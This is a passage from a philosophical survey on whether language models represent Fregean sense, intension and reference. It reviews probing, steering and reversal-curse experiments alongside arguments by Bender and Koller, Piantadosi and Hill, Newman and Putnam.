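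Rewording a question can greatly change a model's answers. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase or translate a question and compared its answers to the two versions. Because the model wrote the second version itself, the two should have had the same meaning by its own standards. They also asked the identical question twice, because the model's answers are partly random. In the worst English case, questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the answers agreed 88.9% of the time when the question was repeated and 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased. For example, the model named Brigitte Oertli when asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, and Karin Dedler when asked the paraphrase.

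Ohmer and colleagues studied only the outputs of a 2023 model, and they acknowledge using Frege's word "sense" loosely. On their test, an ideal model gives the same answer however the question is worded. In an opaque context, an ideal model must give different answers to sentences that differ only in which name they use. A model that ignored wording altogether would do perfectly on their test but fail in opaque contexts, so researchers need both kinds of test.

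### What a system could learn from statements of equality

Text contains many clues about which expressions stand for the same thing, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a perfect learner could get from such clues. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the denotation of an expression e in a context κ, where the context is the text to its left and right. A language is strongly transparent if

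⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e | empty context⟧

for every expression e and every context κ in which e is valid. Arithmetic is strongly transparent, since "2 + 6" stands for 8 wherever it occurs. The programming language Python is not, because the value of a variable x depends on the lines before it.

The learner can consult an assertion oracle, which reports whether two expressions have the same denotation in a given context:

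ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The oracle is an idealised version of the "assert" statements programmers use to check that two expressions have the same value. It also represents speakers' tendency to say true things. The learner emulates a language if it can use the oracle to build a representation of each expression, and a separate procedure without access to the oracle can then use two representations to tell whether the expressions have the same denotation in any given context.

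Merrill and colleagues prove that, for every strongly transparent language, a learner can use an oracle to give two expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same denotation. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle matches one with e. That string's position in the order is the representation of e. The search always ends because it eventually reaches e itself. Strong transparency guarantees that this match between representation and denotation holds in every context.

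A learner that assigns the same number to "2 + 6" and "8" keeps their extension but discards how each expression presents it. It still makes no mistakes about equivalence, so a model could master a transparent language without representing anything finer than extension.

Their second theorem concerns a set of languages that are not strongly transparent. Each contains short Python programs with a number n written into them and a constant M that the learner cannot see. One program prints the result of leq(), a function that checks whether n is less than M, and another prints True. The learner has to work out when "leq()" and "True" have the same value. Suppose that it asks about finitely many values of n, the largest of which is N, and the oracle always answers that the two expressions are equal. These answers fit both a language in which M is infinite and one in which M is N + 1. The learner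 builds the same representations for both languages, so when n is greater than N, they give a wrong answer for one of them. If n had a known upper limit, the learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, so the theorem relies on n having no such limit.

Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder. Their denotations also depend only on the surrounding text and not on the state of the world, so the main results don't concern intensions in Carnap's sense. In an appendix, they add possible worlds. They count a sentence as true if it is true in every world, let the oracle answer "yes" only if two sentences agree in every world, and argue that the earlier results carry over. But the argument has a gap. Neither "the coin landed heads" nor "the coin landed tails" is true in every world, so they get the same value, yet the oracle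 answers "no" because they disagree in some worlds. The oracle compares Carnap's intensions, which are finer than the single value the appendix assigns to each sentence.

### Language models trained on a logic

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether trained models behave as the theory suggests. They first used a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not", such as (((¬T) ∨ F) ∨ (¬T)). They trained two models from scratch, each with about 87 million parameters. One predicted the next token, as GPT-2 does, and the other filled in hidden tokens, as BERT does. The training text consisted of pairs of formulas with the same truth value, joined by an equals sign. These pairs served as the oracle. No formula appeared next to a bare T or F.

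They then made the language non-transparent without changing its strings. In the altered version, (¬T) also makes every T in the neighbouring part of the formula count as F, and (¬F) makes every F there count as T. The value of a T now depends on what is next to it.

The researchers trained probes to judge whether two new formulas had the same truth value. They also tested the models directly by checking whether a model gave the correct truth value a higher probability. The table shows accuracy in percent. Untrained models scored about 50% on every test.

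| Test | Next-token model, transparent | Next-token model, altered | Masked model, transparent | Masked model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe that weights tokens by attention | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Direct evaluation | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

The altered language was harder for both models, although the 82.5% is an average over five training runs of the probe, and one run stayed at around 50%. The models also needed unusual training text. The simple probe scored 98.8% only if the text also contained a = a, b = b and b = a for every a = b. Without the trivial equations a = a and b = b, it scored at chance. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary English seldom includes sentences like "Corgis are Corgis".

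In the altered language, T stands for different things in different places, so its meaning depends on context, like a pronoun's. Opaque contexts such as belief reports are different. "Superman" seems to stand for the same man inside and outside a belief report, but one can't always replace it with "Clark Kent" inside the report.

### Opaque contexts in English

Wu and colleagues prove that a language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent, provided it is compositional. This means that the denotation of a sentence depends only on the denotations of its parts and how they combine. Write a sentence as l e r, where e is the name and l and r are the text on either side:

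⟦l e r⟧ = f(⟦l⟧, ⟦e⟧, ⟦r⟧)

Suppose the language is strongly transparent, and let e₁ and e₂ be two names for the same thing. Each name keeps its denotation between l and r, and l and r keep theirs whichever name is between them. The function f therefore receives the same three inputs for both sentences and returns the same result. But in an opaque context the results differ for some pair of names for the same thing, so a language with an opaque context is not strongly transparent.

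The proof assumes that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same denotation when they stand alone. Wu and colleagues follow a common view in linguistics that words normally stand for extensions and that verbs like "believes" switch them to intensions. Someone who assigns every name a fine-grained content would deny that the two names have the same denotation, and on that view Superman sentences do not rule out strong transparency.

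For the experiment, the researchers paired names with descriptions and put them into sentences with two kinds of verb. They illustrate the idea with Yuri Gagarin:

- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not equivalent, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space.
- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, because what he speaks doesn't depend on what he knows about Laos.

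The dataset covered languages, religions and capital cities. It included only facts that the model under test could already complete, such as that the official language of Laos is Lao. This left 1,606 facts for GPT-2-XL and 2,962 for BERT-large. A simple probe used the model's vectors to classify each pair of sentences as equivalent or not.

The probe was 100% accurate on both models, but it could do this by spotting a verb like "wants", since the label depended only on the verb. The researchers therefore joined two clauses, one with each kind of verb, and changed the wording in only one of them. "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" keeps its meaning if "Lao" is replaced with "the official language of Laos", but not if "Yuri Gagarin" is replaced with "the first person in space". The added clauses are called attractors because their verbs can mislead the probe. Accuracy fell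 to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. The GPT-2 probe mostly answered "equivalent", so it was right on 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 15.5% of the others.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the two sentences of each pair, which is how closely their vectors point in the same direction, using only the sentences without attractors. If the models represented opacity, equivalent pairs should have been more similar. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-2 (p = 0.64 and 0.66 on two tests) or BERT (p = 0.45 and 0.57). After a correction to BERT's vectors, one test gave p = 0.03, but the non-equivalent pairs were the more similar ones. The tests compared only six verbs of each kind, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

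A probe that scores at chance doesn't show that a model lacks the information. In the logic experiment, the simple probe scored 50.1% on the masked model, but the model scored 95.4% when the researchers evaluated it directly. They also used a simple probe for the English sentences, on a single vector per sentence, so its failure there is weaker evidence than it looks. Training GPT-2 and BERT further on the task brought the probe close to 100%, but only with more than 10,000 examples, and Wu and colleagues caution that the models might have learned another shortcut.

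The labels are also open to question. A speaker can say "She wants to meet the first person in space" and use the description to pick out Gagarin, whether or not she would describe him that way. On this reading, which philosophers call *de re*, the two Gagarin sentences are equivalent. Wu and colleagues accept that people without training would probably judge such pairs equivalent.

Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model can identify which verbs, such as "wants", block substitution. It wouldn't have shown that "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" have different contents in the model. A better test would use an invented person with two descriptions, state in the text that both describe her, and add that a character called Ana knows her under only one. The model would then answer questions about the person and about Ana's beliefs about her. If swapping the model's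 states for the two descriptions changed its answers about Ana's beliefs but not about the person, a difference in content would be a good explanation.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and BERT from 2018, and current models are far more capable. These results don't show whether a model released in 2026 represents opacity, so researchers would have to test that model directly.

### Knowing an identity in one direction

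Wu and colleagues checked that a model knew each identity by giving it the description and asking for the name. This may not be enough, because a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A", as Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

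The model was given the connection between the composer's name and the description in training, but learned it in only one direction. This differs from Frege's puzzle, in which a person hasn't yet learned that two descriptions refer to the same thing. A person who learns that the evening star is the morning star also learns that the morning star is the evening star. The asymmetry suggests that the model stored a link from one string to a continuation, which needn't involve representing one object under two descriptions. Models can usually reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they store and retrieve facts from training.

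Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) reduced models' difficulty using a fact in reverse by also training on text with the order of its words or segments reversed. Zhengkai Lin and colleagues (2024) found that models could often use a fact in reverse when a multiple-choice question supplied both the name and the description, though this depended on whether the training text had given the name first. So the stored fact is sometimes available in both directions, but the model can't always retrieve it.

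A test that uses two expressions for the same thing should check that the model can identify each from the other, and preferably state the identity in the prompt. Otherwise a researcher may mistake a one-way association for a difference in sense. Poernomo's pilot on the names of Venus may have a similar problem.

### Whether neural networks are purely extensional

In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024), the computer scientist Walid Saba asserts that deep neural networks have a "purely extensional" architecture, and that language models therefore can't reason about intensions. He defines an intension as the set of all properties that one can ascribe to an object. By this definition, "2 × (3 + 4)" and "6 + 8" have different intensions because they contain different numbers of operators, even though both equal 14.

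Saba's evidence is five prompts. In one, Mary teaches her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, and the model accepts that she taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. In another, the model treats "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" as interchangeable, although John, the person in the prompt, may not know they were the same man. Saba reports no scores and no controls. He also overlooks the *de re* reading, in which if Mary told her friends something about Madrid, she also told them something about the capital of Spain. Saba counts that inference as an error.

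At most, Saba's prompts show that a model sometimes swaps expressions where it shouldn't. This doesn't establish anything about the architecture. A purely extensional system, like the learner in the first theorem of Merrill and colleagues, gives the same representation to every expression with the same denotation, but a transformer doesn't have to. "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" enter as different tokens, and the model can treat them differently at every layer. In Saba's prompts, the model presumably made errors because it had learned that the two expressions refer to the same thing and answered as if Mary or John knew this too.

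Saba's claim also conflicts with his own definition, because a network can detect the number of operators in a formula from its input. Evidence that networks are not purely extensional is therefore easy to get, and for the same reason it shows little. Differences between strings are enough to refute Saba, but a claim that networks distinguish content more finely than by extension needs differences that remain after the controls for wording.

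### Separating an object from its role in a question

If a model represents one object under two descriptions, its activations should contain something that stands for the object regardless of the description. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a candidate, which they called binding identifiers, in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). When a text mentions several people and their attributes, a model seems to attach one of these vectors to each person and a matching vector to that person's attribute. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, illustrates this with "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo". If a researcher swaps the identifiers, the model answers as if Alice were in Tokyo.

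A binding identifier marks which things go together without describing any of them. Paperno compares it to the file cards that the linguist Irene Heim used to explain how listeners keep track of the people and things in a conversation. A researcher could use identifiers to test co-reference. The text might mention a baker and a masked swimmer, then reveal that they are the same woman. If the model then applies facts about the swimmer to the baker, and changing a single identifier disrupts both sets of facts, this would be evidence that the model represents one object under two descriptions. But a binding identifier belongs to one text, so it couldn't explain how a model knows from its training that Superman is Clark Kent.

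The most detailed experiment on separating objects from descriptions concerns spatial questions. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) studied questions like "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?" To answer, a model has to know where both objects are and which one to locate. They call the object to be located the target and the other the reference. "Landmark" is a better word here, because "reference" already has Frege's meaning.

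The correct answer reverses if only the objects trade places (a location swap) or if only the question changes, to ask where the blue square is relative to the red circle (a role reversal). The researchers gave models that accept both images and text either a picture of the scene or a written description of it. They gave the same descriptions to the text-only language models on which these models were built.

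Accuracy on individual questions can hide inconsistent answers to paired questions. On photographs from the What'sUp benchmark, one version of the LLaVA model answered 88.85% of questions correctly, but it answered both questions correctly in only 81.03% of role-reversal pairs and 78.31% of location-swap pairs. Two other language models scored 50% on artificial scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and they never answered both questions in a pair correctly.

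To find how the models represent location, Song and colleagues took the activation at each mention of an object and subtracted the average for objects of the same colour and shape. They then averaged what was left over all objects in the same position. This gave a location identifier for "left", another for "right" and so on. For each object in a question, they added the difference between two of these vectors to the model's activation:

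h ← h + α(ID_new − ID_old)

Here α sets the strength of the change. The change made the model treat the objects as if they had swapped places, though the image and text stayed the same. At the most effective layer, it reversed the answer in 75.0%, 93.8% and 87.5% of cases for the three models when they saw an image. With text alone, it reversed at most 46.4% to 65.1% of answers, depending on which of the three language models was tested. Random vectors of the same length and vectors for the wrong axis had much weaker effects.

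Researchers found a direction for an object's role by comparing the activation for the same object when it was the target and when it was the landmark. They averaged these differences over questions that mentioned the target first and questions that mentioned the landmark first, so the direction could not simply reflect word order. The differences for new examples pointed in much the same direction. Steering the models against this direction reduced their preference for the correct answer more than steering with random directions did.

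The researchers estimated the direction on artificial scenes, then steered three models toward it on photographs, using three kinds of input. This raised role-reversal consistency in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points. Location-swap consistency rose in seven cases, by as much as 9.4 points, stayed level in one and fell slightly in one.

An improvement in how the model handles roles is a simpler explanation for that last result than the role direction also carrying information about location. To pass a location-swap test, a model has to answer two questions correctly, and it needs the roles for both, so any improvement in its handling of roles could raise the score. A more direct test of separateness would check that steering the role doesn't change the model's estimate of each object's position, and that steering the position doesn't change its estimate of the roles.

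Some of the apparent separation is also guaranteed by the experiment's design. When the researchers copied activations from the scene part of the input into a role-reversed run, nothing changed because the copied activations were identical to those they replaced. The scene came before the question, and these models process input from left to right.

The experiments covered only four relations, with two or three objects at fixed positions and questions from templates. The researchers studied the activations of three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the copying experiments used only pairs that the models answered correctly. The steering results on photographs suggest that the role direction is not specific to the artificial scenes.

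### Is a role in a question a sense?

Paperno, who worked on the spatial study, interprets it using Frege's ideas. He treats the location identifier as a property of the *Bedeutung* (the referent), because it changes when the scene changes and stays the same when the roles are reversed. He treats the role direction as a component of the *Sinn* (the sense), because it changes with the question but not with the scene. He concludes that the experiment tests Frege's view that *Sinn* and *Bedeutung* are separable.

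"The red circle" presents the circle by its colour and shape, whether the question asks where the circle is or uses it as a landmark, so the role is not a good example of a way of presenting an object. The reversal changes which place the phrase fills in the relation "left of". In the same way, "Romeo loves Juliet" and "Juliet loves Romeo" express different thoughts, but each name has the same sense in both. Paperno calls the role a "structural component of the sense", which is reasonable if he means the sense of the whole question. A separable role direction then shows that a model distinguishes two questions about the same scene, but not that it has two ways of presenting one object.

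Calling location a property of the referent is also a stretch for the text-only models. In that condition, a location swap changes a description, and there may be no scene apart from the description. The location identifier tracks where the text places an object, which is still different from the object's role in the question. The experiment therefore separates two kinds of information that the model extracts from its input, but it doesn't show whether either kind concerns a referent.

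Paperno proposes another experiment that would test senses more directly. A model is shown a red circle and has to refer to it in a sentence about its position. If the scene contains no other circle, "the circle" is enough to identify it. If there is also a blue circle, the model has to use "the red circle". The object stays the same, and only the description needed to identify it changes. Paperno connects this to older programs for generating descriptions, such as one by Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter from 1995. Their algorithm starts with an object and adds attributes, one at a time, if they rule out at least one other object in the scene. Because the algorithm selects these attributes before the program chooses any words, Paperno regards it as choosing a sense.

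A neural network might follow the same order, fixing the object, then the attributes, then the words. It might instead produce a likely phrase that refers to whatever happens to fit, or settle the object and the description together. Paperno suggests checking from which layer a probe can recover the object's position, and from which layer the competition between "circle" and "red" depends on the other objects. If the position comes first, that would support the Fregean order. This test only applies if the model's wording changes with the other objects.

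This test would still need controls for wording. A difference between the model's states for "the circle" and "the red circle" could be a difference in how likely the model is to output "red". The researcher could use synonymous descriptions of the same object, such as "the large circle" and "the big circle", and check that their states are more alike than the states for "the red circle" and "the large circle".

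### Testing concepts that nothing falls under

Superman and Clark Kent are a strange example of two names for the same thing, because neither exists. Frege allowed for names without a reference, although he thought, as Schüle notes, that people ordinarily assume a name has one. Empty concepts are the main case for testing the no-instances claim.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. They found some latents that were active on the names of films, cities, songs and athletes the model had information about, and others that were active on names it did not recognise. Steering with these latents could make a model refuse to answer questions about a famous person, or invent facts about an unknown one. They therefore track whether the model has information about a name. A model has a lot of information about unicorns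 and may have none about a real footballer from the third division, so a researcher cannot treat "unrecognised" as "non-existent".

The test could use unicorns and gryphons (creatures with an eagle's head and wings and a lion's body). The researcher collects activations from passages that describe each creature without naming it, such as one about a white horse with a single horn that only a maiden could tame. As with the location identifiers, the researcher subtracts the average for mythical animals and keeps the remainder as that creature's component. The researcher then replaces the gryphon component with the unicorn component while the model reads about a gryphon, and asks the model questions about the animal. The expected results depend on which concepts the researcher swaps.

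| Pair | Extensions | What should change if the states have different contents |
|---|---|---|
| "Gryphon" and "griffin" | Both empty | Nothing, since these are spellings of one word |
| "Unicorn" and "gryphon" | Both empty | Answers about horns, wings and diet, but not about whether the animal exists |
| "Unicorn" and "rhinoceros" | One empty, one not | Answers about the animal's body, and about whether it exists |
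| "Unicorn" and an invented word such as "blonk" | Both empty | The model should lose its detailed answers, or gain them if the swap goes the other way |

If swapping "unicorn" and "gryphon" had the predicted effects and the spelling control had none, the model would be using different states for the two concepts, in ways that fit their labels, even though neither concept applies to any real animal. This would support the claims that a representation can express a concept with no instances and that two concepts can differ even when they apply to exactly the same things. It would count against the view that a representation's content is the set of animals it applies to, since that set is empty for both concepts.

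Following Goodman, one could still say that the contents are two non-empty sets of texts, unicorn-texts and gryphon-texts. Testing on descriptions written after the model's training would show that the states work on new texts, but it would not refute this reply, because the sets could include texts that nobody has written yet.

A harder version of the test uses concepts that could not have instances, such as "round square" and "largest prime number". Carnap's account gives these the same intension, so any difference between them would have to come from something finer than his functions. A researcher could check whether the model's state for "largest prime number" leads it to infer that the thing is odd, and whether its state for "round square" leads it to infer that the thing has four corners. The same test could use "equilateral" and "equiangular", with a character who has measured a triangle's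 sides but knows no geometry. Suppose the model says that she knows the triangle is equilateral but may not know that it is equiangular, and its states for the two concepts produce that difference when a researcher swaps them across several wordings. The difference can't then come from a triangle that has one property without the other, because no such triangle exists.

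## Judging whether relations among representations can fix a meaning

Suppose a model passes the unicorn test, so that swapping its states for "unicorn" and "gryphon" changes its answers about horns and wings as one would expect from the labels. The researcher can then say that the two states differ in content, but what gives the first state the content "unicorn" is still unclear, since no unicorn ever affected the model or anyone who wrote its training text. The world-independent claim is that the state's relations to the model's other states are enough. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly debated this by asking whether a system trained only on text could learn what words mean.

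### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it could not. They call the marks, sounds and gestures of a language its form. Meaning, in their sense, is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

"Climbing towards NLU" defines meaning as a relation between E, the set of expressions, and I, the set of communicative intents that people use them to evoke. "Open the window!", for example, is paired with a wish about a window. Text contains expressions but no intents, so the paper concludes that a model trained only on text cannot learn which expression goes with which intent.

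They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only write "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give her useful advice.

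A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus's failure to do so no longer makes the point well. But the octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, even if it got better at conversation.

Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the code alone doesn't show. Real code contains some clues, such as "assert" statements, which Merrill and colleagues idealised as an oracle that reports whether two expressions have equal values. But this information may not be enough to determine what any of the values are.

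Whether relations among representations can fix a meaning depends largely on how meaning is defined. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, a system that has only language lacks one side of that relation. Anyone who thinks meaning comes from relations among a system's own states will reject this definition.

### Piantadosi and Hill's reply

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning, and that this assumption fits badly with how people think.

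The first argument concerns concepts that have no referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", and can reason that a king of San Francisco, if there were one, would live in the Presidio. This supports the claim that a concept can have meaning without having instances, but it is a weaker objection to Bender and Koller, who allow communicative intents to be about a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind.

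People also use terms without knowing what the terms refer to. Most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration could not say what mass ultimately is. Nobody has considered everything that could count as a postage stamp. A stamp might be made of glass, exist only online or, among intelligent ants, be a pheromone. Piantadosi and Hill infer that reference can't determine the concept, but ignorance of a referent doesn't show that a term has none. A person may refer to mass through a chain of communication that leads back to physicists, in which case the referent would depend on something the person doesn't know.

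They propose that a concept's role explains what people infer from it. Roughly, a postage stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card. Relations to other concepts can also make an odd category sensible. "Prime numbers or apples" looks arbitrary until one learns that the category is "topics of conversation with Wilma", and that Wilma is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm.

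If role determines meaning, a researcher has to settle whether a model has meanings by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not by looking at its architecture, training data or objective. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn these relations from text because people drew on their concepts to write it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a 1980 result by Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of one dimension.

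Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they expect perception and action to make a model's concepts richer. Their view is therefore weaker than the world-independent claim. It allows that internal relations give a state some meaning and that contact with the world adds more.

### How a system could acquire a role

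A symbol means "and", on this account, only if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. Piantadosi and Hill explain how a network could come to have such symbols through Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic in which the parts of one system imitate the behaviour of another. In the standard encoding of logic, every symbol is a function:

TRUE(x, y) = x

FALSE(x, y) = y

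AND(p, q) = p(q, p)

TRUE returns the first of two things and FALSE returns the second. If "p and q" is defined as p(q, p), then "true and false" becomes TRUE(FALSE, TRUE), which returns FALSE. The other three combinations also give the correct results. The definitions don't refer to truth, but the functions interact as the truth values do. Piantadosi has shown how a learner could build lists, trees, numbers and quantifiers in the same way. He and Hill suggest that training could lead a network's internal dynamics to encode the roles of a domain.

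The example also shows a limit. If we call the first function "false" and the second "true", the third returns "true" if either input is "true", so it is "or". The same three functions, with the same relations to one another, therefore fit "true, false, and" and "false, true, or" equally well. One could choose between these readings by checking which value goes with the sentences that the system asserts, but this uses what the system does with the values as well as how they combine.

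Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model that obeys the rules for "and" does not express conjunction unless the items it connects already express propositions. Their example is an electronic AND-gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, but whose 1 and 0 could stand for on and off, bright and dim, or high and low voltage. They think that a model's outputs do not express propositions, partly because it uses the same vector for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only of the model's starting vector for the word, so this part of their case is weak, but the gate example does not depend on it.

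### The concept of a cat and the concept of the word "cat"

Researchers argued over a similar question before large language models. Distributional semantics represents a word by a vector that summarises the contexts in which the word occurs. The usual complaint was that such vectors miss reference, truth and entailment. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, reply that a word's meaning was never supposed to supply these, because "words do not refer, speakers do". A speaker can use "the red cat is chasing a mouse" to describe a ginger cat, a cat painted red or, in the right setting, a red car driving behind a motorbike. They take a word's meaning to be what all its uses have in common, and argue that a vector that abstracts over those uses is a good model of it.

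This argument defends distributional semantics by conceding that it lacks much of what Bender and Koller said it lacked. Both sides agree that reference depends on what speakers intend, but they disagree about whether what remains without speakers counts as meaning.

Westera and Boleda also say that a vector built from occurrences of the word "cat" models the concept of the word, which includes being a noun and rhyming with "hat", and not the concept of the animal, which includes having fur and four legs. The two concepts differ in what they entail, since every cat is an animal but the word "cat" is not the word "animal". Adding pictures of cats to the contexts would not help, in their view, because the vector would still summarise where the word occurs.

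This gives little support to the world-independent claim, because a concept of the word "cat" has an extension, the occurrences of that word, and the word is part of the world that produced the vector. Westera and Boleda's reading also fits a single word's vector better than a latent like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, since the inputs that activated that latent don't all share any one word.

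### If every relation counts

Anyone who says that relations fix content has to say which relations count. Suppose they all do, and engineers train one of two identical models on one extra sentence, "Otters hold hands while they sleep." The state for "otter" now has a new relation to the states for "hand" and "sleep", and through them the change reaches every other state. The two models would then share no concepts, and without a shared concept of an otter they could not even disagree about otters. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, list this problem, radical meaning holism, among the well-known difficulties of conceptual role semantics.

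One response is to let only some relations fix a meaning. Perhaps having one horn is part of the concept of a unicorn, but appearing on the Scottish royal arms is just something people know about unicorns. This requires a principled distinction between relations that make up a meaning and relations that merely record facts. Quine attacked this kind of distinction in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, and many philosophers think nobody has successfully defended it since.

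The other response is to require only that contents be similar rather than identical. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended such an account, which he called state-space semantics. Each unit of a network supplies one dimension of a space, a concept is a position or region in that space, and two systems have similar concepts if those positions or regions are similar. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that comparing positions in two spaces requires first deciding which dimensions correspond. Two brains or networks may have different numbers of units, and matching their dimensions by what they represent would assume the sameness of content that the account was meant to replace.

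Churchland answered in 1998 that one can compare the distances between points and ignore the dimensions. Suppose that in one network the states for "cat" and "dog" are 2 units apart, those for "cat" and "car" are 8 apart, and those for "dog" and "car" are 9 apart. In a larger network, the distances are 20, 78 and 92. The pattern is nearly the same, although no dimension of the first network matches any dimension of the second. Researchers have since developed many measures of this kind.

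Similarity allows two models to share a concept approximately. A model that has learned something new about otters still has nearly the same concept as before, much as Piantadosi and Hill hold that people enriched their concept of water when they found out that it is H₂O. But similarity comes in degrees, so concept A may be similar enough to B, and B to C, when A is not similar enough to C. A researcher who says that two latents in different models both represent "philosophy" therefore has to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold, and another researcher could reasonably choose differently and disagree.

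Representations in two networks may also have different contents even when the distances among them are similar. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on models with different architectures that have similar representational geometry but respond to different properties of their inputs. The two alarm networks, one trained on temperature and the other on humidity, are an extreme case because their geometry is identical.

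### Different things with the same structure

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928, in a review of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell had argued that we know the qualities of our own perceptions, but only the structure of the physical world that causes them. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets out Newman's reply and a proof of the theorem behind it. Let S be a set U of objects with some relations R₁, …, Rₖ among them. Let V be any other set with at least as many members, and let r pair each member of U with a different member of V. For each relation R on U, define a relation R′ on V by

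R′(r(a), r(b)) if and only if R(a, b)

The members of V that r uses, together with the new relations, have exactly the structure of S. This requires only that V have enough members.

Newman gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances, the people and the dots have the same structure, even though being acquainted and being joined by a line are different relations. Someone who knew only the structure couldn't tell whether it belonged to the people or to the dots. Even knowing that it belonged to the people wouldn't identify the relation. If someone painted lines on the ground between acquaintances, the same people would stand in two different relations with the same structure. Russell accepted the criticism in a letter to Newman and gave up the view that we know only structure.

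The states of a language model, with their distances and effects on one another, can take the place of U. Some relation among the stars in a distant galaxy has the same structure as these states, provided there are enough stars. If "the model's states match the world" means only that some relation in the world has the same structure, we learn almost nothing about the model or the world from the claim.

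One reply is that most of the relations Newman's theorem supplies are just lists of pairs that have nothing else in common. Newman called such relations fictitious. He argued that his opponent couldn't exclude them, because someone who knows only structure can't tell real relations from fictitious ones. In the 1980s, David Lewis responded to a later version of the problem by arguing that the world itself makes some properties and relations more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones unless something prevents it. If he is right, far fewer matches are eligible. But then the naturalness of properties and relations outside the model helps to fix its content, which the world-independent claim rules out.

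In a different reply, Votsis points out that discovering which structure the world has is not trivial, even if mathematicians can construct the same structure without looking at the world. Adding 133 and 123 is arithmetic, but counting two piles of that many objects gives information about the piles. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* similarly distinguishes knowing only that some suitable relations exist, which amounts to knowing how many things there are, from knowing the structure of particular relations without knowing what the objects are. A researcher who finds that a model's colour states are arranged like colours has learned something of the second kind, but it doesn't follow that the states are about colours.

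The American philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the problem from structure to language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Let I be the ordinary interpretation of English, which gives each name a an object I(a) and each predicate F a class of things I(F). Let π be any rearrangement of the objects in the world that sends each one to a different place. Define a new interpretation:

I′(a) = π(I(a))

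I′(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)}

Since π never sends two things to the same place, I′(a) is in I′(F) exactly when I(a) is in I(F). Suppose π swaps Paris with Rome and leaves everything else alone. Under the new interpretation, "Paris" refers to Rome, and "is in France" is true of Rome and of everything in France except Paris. "Paris is in France" is still true. Putnam showed how to do this in every possible world at once, so each sentence keeps its intension, Carnap's term for the function from worlds to truth values. Even knowing which sentences are true in each possible world would therefore not determine what the words refer to.

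Putnam argued that adding a sentence such as "'Paris' refers to the city that caused people to start using the name" would not fix what "Paris" refers to, because the words in that sentence, including "refers" and "caused", can also be reinterpreted. Critics replied that actual causes fix reference, whether or not anyone has a sentence about them. This may be correct, but it relies on causes outside the model.

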